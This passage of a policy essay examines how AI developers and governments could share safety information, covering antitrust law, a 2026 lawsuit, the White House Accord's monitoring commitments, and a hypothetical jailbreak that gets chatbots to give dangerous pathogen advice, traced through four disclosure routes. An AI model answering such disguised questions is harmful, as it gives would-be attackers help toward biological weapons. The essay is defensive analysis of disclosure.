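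The British and American government institutes that test AI models belong to an international network, but they have much better access to the leading developers than its other members do. Thurnherr proposes that they share information with the network if it contains no company secrets and a leak could neither advance AI capabilities nor endanger national security. Otherwise they would withhold it from the network for now, though they might still share it with a close ally. Unclear cases would depend on national priorities.

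Thurnherr treats definitions of an AI incident and testing standards as easy to share, puts detailed testing methods and results for released models in the middle, and withholds results for unreleased models and detailed reports of break-ins at developers. Sorting the information instead of the members lets one body handle both harmless and sensitive material, as colour labels do. But the withheld reports are often the most useful ones. Thurnherr would withhold them because companies share with the institutes voluntarily and might stop if an institute passed their secrets to other countries.

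Hersman, who used to run the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, proposes an "AI Threat Fusion Center" for material too secret for any of these bodies. Developers don't know what intelligence agencies have learned about groups seeking biological weapons, and the agencies don't see what such groups ask chatbots. The centre would combine both kinds of information, assess the danger and run classified tests on models. Companies would report suspicious patterns of use and high-risk questions, but not records that identify users. Government and industry would govern the centre jointly, and firewalls would keep regulators and prosecutors from using what companies supplied.

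Security clearance is the main limit on this plan. Clearances take a long time to get and are open only to US citizens, while AI companies employ many foreigners. Hersman therefore suggests a small core of cleared experts and less sensitive summaries for everyone else. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from a Georgetown University research centre, also supports sharing intelligence with developers but warns that some of it would reveal classified sources or methods. CISA has closed its service for classified indicators, which is a discouraging precedent. Hersman's centre would have a better chance if, instead of secret lists of addresses, it supplied analysis of what an attacker wants, which companies can't work out from their own records.

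| Proposal | Members | Who sees what | Who pays | Government's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gekker and colleagues | Frontier developers, major users of AI, public agencies | Levels of access, not yet designed | Members, through fees | Exchanges information in both directions |
| Banerjee and Aarne | Five developers, four cloud businesses, four agencies | No levels proposed | Not specified | Homeland Security sets it up; agencies are members |
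| Thurnherr | Government AI institutes | Depends on how sensitive the information is | Governments fund their institutes | Governments are the members |
| Hersman | Frontier developers and national security agencies; allies perhaps later | Cleared core; summaries for others | Government and companies share costs | Supplies secure premises and intelligence; shares control |

Kolt and colleagues also propose that only developers that contribute information should receive any. This rule resembles the Cyber Threat Alliance's and would work in most of these bodies. Independent experts would be exempt because they would advise governments instead of contributing reports.

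### What competitors may lawfully tell one another

Developers often cite antitrust law as a reason for caution. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute, forbids agreements between companies that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts normally condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output without considering their benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm to it.

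Felstead thinks most exchanges of safety information would probably survive that test. The risk rises if the companies also reveal future prices, release dates, product plans or customers, since rivals who know these things can stop competing without a formal deal. Access to an unreleased model might be enough for a rival to guess some of them. Felstead's main worry is that uncertainty will discourage companies from legal sharing.

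The 2015 Act's antitrust protection for threat information removes some of the uncertainty while the Act remains in force. A description of how hackers broke into a developer's servers clearly qualifies. A jailbreak may qualify as a way of defeating a security control, but lawyers could dispute that. A finding that a model gives unusually good advice about pathogens involves no attack on a computer system, so it probably falls outside the Act.

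Developers have other, partial protections. A 1993 law on joint research guarantees the rule of reason for many joint tests carried out under a contract, and reduces the risk of triple damages for partners that notify the government. It excludes agreements that restrict output. A company can also ask the Justice Department in advance how it would react to a planned collaboration. A 2014 policy statement reassures companies that share technical cyber threat information. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill, modelled on the 2015 Act, that would exempt exchanges about "frontier model risk".

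The FTC and the Justice Department currently have no general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They issued guidelines in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. In February 2026 they asked the public what new guidelines should say, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. Restoring the old guidelines would help AI developers little, because the safe zone covered partners with a combined share of no more than 20% of a market, and the members of the Frontier Model Forum very likely exceed that.

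The legal problem is harder when companies act together on what they have shared. Felstead analyses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a danger test, and the other developers pause similar work once they are told. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A contract to pause together looks like a limit on output, which courts usually condemn outright. The companies would have a somewhat better defence if an independent auditor ran the tests and they promised the auditor to pause. A pause required by law would be legal. A sharing body can therefore send out warnings with fairly little risk, but should leave each member to decide what to do about its own releases.

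### The lawsuit and the White House Accord

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development for safety. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly responded favourably the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued all four companies. They argue that an agreed slowdown makes their subscriptions worth less, and they want to represent subscribers nationwide. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

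The plaintiffs will have to prove that there was an agreement. Felstead notes that courts have found no Section 1 violation when rivals merely watch and follow one another, and public replies to an essay fall well short of a contract. The complaint concerns the pace of development, not the exchange of warnings, but it could still make lawyers nervous about private safety meetings, because the records of a meeting might contain evidence of an agreement that the public statements lack.

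Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a much broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

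Antitrust officials were skeptical of an exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use it to keep rivals out. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also quotes Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, as saying that legitimate safety and security work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, offered to meet with any lab that has a concrete concern. The lawyer Evan Miller also writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

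These statements weaken the case for a broad exemption, but they don't protect anyone from a private lawsuit, and a later administration could take a different view. A narrow law for technical warnings about AI would deal with both problems. It could exclude any agreement about prices, output or release dates, so it would do little to help incumbents keep out competitors.

On 29 September, eleven days after the lawsuit, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses the president's preferred term for AI. Each company promised four layers of control: monitoring of its models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards and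 best practices. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

Regular meetings could help build trust, since practitioners in other industries so highly valued knowing one another personally. But companies can meet about standards and agree on how to test a model without telling one another what their tests found. The outside auditors may be more useful, because one that worked for several developers could notice the same weakness in each. But the accord sets up no common auditor and no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

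A voluntary accord also doesn't change the Sherman Act. The president's signature probably makes a federal case over the meetings themselves unlikely, but it doesn't stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing. The companies would be wise to publish the meeting agendas and not discuss release schedules there.

### Who gets in

Critics fear that such arrangements will become a closed club of large companies that write the rules for everyone. The accord and the Forum's agreement each have six corporate signatories, and four companies signed both. In August the White House went over its framework for vetting frontier models with leading companies but had no plans to publish it, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories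 were unhappy to be left out. China Daily, a state newspaper, called the proposed agreement to slow development a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The newspaper has an interest in attacking an American plan that also aimed to slow China's progress, but smaller American companies could make the same complaint.

A developer excluded from a sharing body misses warnings that would make its models safer, and some of the resulting harm falls on its customers. Members may also gain a commercial advantage if customers or regulators start to treat membership as proof of safety. The rule that only contributors may receive information could make both problems worse, because a small laboratory with three safety researchers has few discoveries to share.

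Defenders of small groups reply that such groups can start sooner. Even with six members, the Forum needed about a year to settle what companies could share. Twenty developers of different sizes and countries would probably have taken longer, and some might have refused to send anything sensitive to the rest. Hersman recommends starting with biological risks, where there is relative agreement, and adding topics and participants later. She thinks an imperfect arrangement now is better than an ideal one that comes too late. The coalition that fought the Conficker worm also began with people who knew one another, and it could act within days.

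That argument justifies starting small, but not staying small. The Conficker coalition expanded because it needed the registries of more than a hundred countries. A group of AI developers has no such need to expand, and its members may like being exclusive. The founders could easily publish the conditions for entry and a date for considering the first newcomers. They could judge applicants on their ability to keep secrets and act on warnings, rather than on how much they contribute. They could also give outsiders a version of each warning that is safe to release.

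### One jailbreak by four routes

A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of body matters. Suppose a developer's testers find a way to disguise questions so that its chatbot gives dangerous advice about pathogens, and the same wording works on two rivals' public chatbots. The developer has the exact wording, a general description of the trick, a filter that blocks it, and the chatbots' answers. It should leave the answers out of every report, since nobody needs them to fix the problem and sending them might break export law.

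The example also assumes that ten developers have vulnerable models, six of them in a closed group, and that several hundred businesses run services built on those models. It assumes a 0.5% chance that any one holder leaks the information, as in the earlier estimate of the best group size. The times below are guesses.

In a closed peer group, the developer sends the exact wording and the filter to the five other members on Monday. They can try the trick on their own models within minutes, so they don't have to take the developer's word for it. By Tuesday all six may have blocked it. With six developers holding the details, the chance of a leak is about 3%. But five competitors now know whose safeguards failed, and the four developers outside the group know nothing. Someone who has already discovered the trick can move to one of those four.

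**The sector centre.** The developer reports to the centre's staff, who test the trick and remove the company's name. On Thursday they send the exact wording to all ten developers and a general warning to the businesses. A company with a chatbot for students could then watch for odd questions or switch a feature off. Eleven organisations, counting the centre, now hold the wording, so the chance of a leak is about 5%. The general warning will probably get out, and attackers would then learn that a trick exists but not what it is. The three-day wait depends on the centre having staff who understand both machine learning and security, and Gekker and colleagues say such people are scarce.

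In an open exchange, the developer publishes everything on Monday. All ten developers learn of the trick at once, and so do academics, who may find variations that the first team missed. Criminals learn of it too, and can use it that evening against any developer that hasn't yet reacted. If the developer waits a month before publishing, companies that run their own models have time to add a filter, provided someone warns them privately. But people who have downloaded an open model may never update it.

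An open exchange could check strangers' reports more easily than the COVID-19 coalition, which could confirm only what antivirus companies already knew. Anyone with access to a model can test a new jailbreak by trying it, without waiting for someone else to discover it independently. The tester would have to be someone who can be trusted with the model's answer.

In the government hub model, the developer tells officials on Monday. The officials may know from intelligence whether a foreign group has been looking for this kind of advice, which no company could find out. They could warn all ten developers, but first they have to decide what they may release, which could take a week or more. A public leak is unlikely, though a database of working jailbreaks would attract spies.

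A developer risks the most when it reports a jailbreak of its own model. Hersman recounts that in June 2026 the government made Anthropic take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline for 18 days over what the company called a narrow jailbreak. A developer that remembers this will hesitate to report a jailbreak that works on its best product. Hersman's proposed firewall would have to stop officials from acting on such a report, which would be hard if they believed the model endangered the public.

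| Route | Who learns | How soon | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed peer group | Six developers | Within a day | The exact wording, about 3%; rivals know whose safeguards failed |
| Sector centre | Ten developers; hundreds of businesses in outline | About three days | The exact wording, about 5%; the outline, probably |
| Open exchange | Everyone, including criminals | At once, or after an agreed delay | Everything, by design |
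| Government hub | Officials first, then whoever they choose to warn | A week or more | Little to the public; the developer's weakness to its regulator |

The developer can use more than one route. It could send the wording to its peers and the centre on Monday, so that the other four developers have it by Thursday, and publish a description once the filters are in place. If it had seen accounts using the trick in a way that suggested a foreign state, it would have good reason to tell the government on Monday too. Whichever routes it takes, its message should cover only the trick and the filter. If it added that it was holding back its next model until March and hoped the others would do the same, the message could be used as evidence in an antitrust case.
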